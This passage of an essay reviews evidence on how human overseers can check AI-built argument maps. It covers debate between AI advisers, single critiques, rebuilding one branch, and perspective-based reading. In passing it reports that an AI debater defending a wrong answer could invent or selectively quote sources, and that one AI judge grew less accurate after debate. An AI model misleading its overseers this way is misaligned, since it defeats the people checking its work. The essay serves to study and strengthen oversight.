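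| Recchia and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 75% | 69% | 73% (not a significant difference) |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 50% | 49% | 58% |

Rahman and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Their results show why the first column matters. Combining the figures they report, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the single adviser was right, and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong. If people responded in the same way to an adviser who was right more often, the averages would be:

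```
Adviser right 50% of the time:   0.50 x 84 + 0.50 x 37  =  about 60%
Adviser right 75% of the time:   0.75 x 84 + 0.25 x 37  =  about 72%
Debate:                                                    70%
```

So debate's ten-point advantage could disappear with an adviser who was right three-quarters of the time. This estimate is rough, because people might trust a better adviser more. But Recchia and colleagues found something similar. Half of the people in their first experiment read arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot. They did not do significantly better overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

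Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reached a compatible result with AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks when the researchers assigned the adviser's answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than having the judge answer alone. When the AI systems instead chose which answer to defend, judges who also heard an opponent were much better at rejecting wrong answers than judges who heard only one adviser, but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

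In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised one group's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy in the group with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could have come from people abandoning a wrong belief without learning which answer was right.

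Carro and colleagues also looked at combining several people's judgments. When they counted individual votes after a debate, group accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. Among people who went on to discuss the debate, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. An organisation with several overseers might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately before any meeting.

Replacing those overseers with AI models would be risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

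### A rival map or a list of criticisms

The second author may not need to draw a whole map. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it, before a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic was free to agree. Judges did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of the five combinations of models, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

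In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five combinations, but it suggests that the councillor needs a critic who knows more than she does, and that she should check each criticism.

Verification was also important in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where software marked quotations that matched the story exactly. They point out that without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Exact quotations can still be selective. The campaigner could accurately quote the 40% saving and leave out the size of the trial, but an opponent with the same report could quote the missing sentence.

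A critic can miss things too. If the same AI model wrote both sides, both might omit the cost of replacing batteries. The overseer also has twice as many arguments to read, and Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes per claim. These experiments all used prose or computer code, so they don't show whether two opposing maps would be easier to judge than two opposing essays.

### Rebuilding one branch

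The overseer could also build a small part of the map. The councillor might cover up everything below "Electric buses cost less over ten years", read the trial report and the consultant's report, and map that branch herself. Her version might look like this:

```
Electric buses cost less over ten years.

  REASON (A and B together)
    A. Electric buses cut fuel costs.
         EVIDENCE: Two buses saved 40% on fuel from June to August.
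    B. [Their other costs over ten years do not cancel out the saving.]
```

When she uncovered the campaigner's branch, she would see that his figure is 70% rather than her 40%, that he lists the trial twice, and that he includes a point about quietness that her branch lacks. She has also had to write down an assumption about other costs, which might prompt her to ask about the price of the buses and their batteries. Building one branch can therefore reveal false, exaggerated and duplicated evidence, as well as a missing premise.

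It wouldn't reveal the depot, which belongs in another part of the map. Choosing the branch is therefore a gamble, like choosing a sample of boxes. A difference also doesn't prove the campaigner wrong, because the councillor may have misread the report or overlooked something. She would have to recheck the source to settle it.

An overseer can rebuild part of the map. This is slow, as Twardy found with Hume's argument, so it makes most sense for a branch that could change the decision. The closest evidence is from Khudhur and colleagues, whose students understood a text better after correcting their own concept maps against an expert's. Unlike those students, an overseer can't assume that the other map is right.

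### A precedent from software inspection

Software engineers have studied a related way of reviewing documents, called perspective-based reading. Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015) explains that each reviewer makes something that a particular user of the document, such as a tester or a designer, would need. Given a list of requirements, one reviewer might write a test plan and another might sketch a design. Reviewers are likely to get stuck if the document is ambiguous or incomplete.

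The councillor's colleagues could do the same with the bus map. One could use it to draft a ten-year budget, and would soon need the price of the buses and their batteries. Another could draft a charging timetable, and would need to know how much charging the depot can handle. Reviewers could find omissions this way without having to think of the objections themselves.

The evidence for perspective-based reading is mixed. *Empirical investigation of perspective-based reading*, a replication of the original experiment, largely confirmed that individuals and teams find more defects with it than without a set method. The replication also found no significant difference between teams that met and groups whose separate findings the researchers combined, which is similar to Carro and colleagues' result for discussion.

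Perspective-based reading has mixed results against a checklist, which is a tougher baseline. In three studies with a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, teams found more defects in code with perspective-based reading than with a checklist, and with less effort per defect. But 59 students reviewing software designs found about the same share of defects with either method, 69% with perspective-based reading and 70% with a checklist.

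The two methods may suit different reviewers or documents. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, noted that summaries of software engineering experiments often relied on informal methods, which made it hard to judge effect sizes objectively.

The student result suggests that an overseer should try a checklist before anything more demanding. It could cover where each figure came from, whether two boxes share a source, and what would have to be true for each arrow to hold. Using a checklist takes less time than drafting a budget, and on this evidence it might reveal as many faults.

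### Learning to build before evaluating

Overseers could also practice building argument maps, with feedback, before the job begins, and then evaluate prepared maps on the job. The hope is that they would still ask the questions a builder asks, such as which claims belong together and what has been left unstated.

Lenski and colleagues found that practice in constructing concept maps helped students learn from finished ones, but the finished maps were correct. The Carnegie Mellon students who had practised building diagrams had none to evaluate on their later problem. Neither result shows whether training in building maps makes people better at finding faults in an argument map.

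To find out, researchers could train one group to build maps and another to evaluate them, a comparison the mapping courses didn't make. They could then give both groups new prepared maps, some sound and some with planted faults. The sound maps are needed because training might just make people more suspicious. The researchers should also count omissions and bad arrows separately, since practice in building could easily help with one and not the other.

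If the training worked, it could take little time per map for people who review many maps. For an overseer who evaluates 200 maps a year, the ten hours of practice that Melbourne students averaged would come to three minutes per map in the first year. She would still need to consult sources and people who know the subject, because she can't learn how many buses the depot can charge by practicing with maps.
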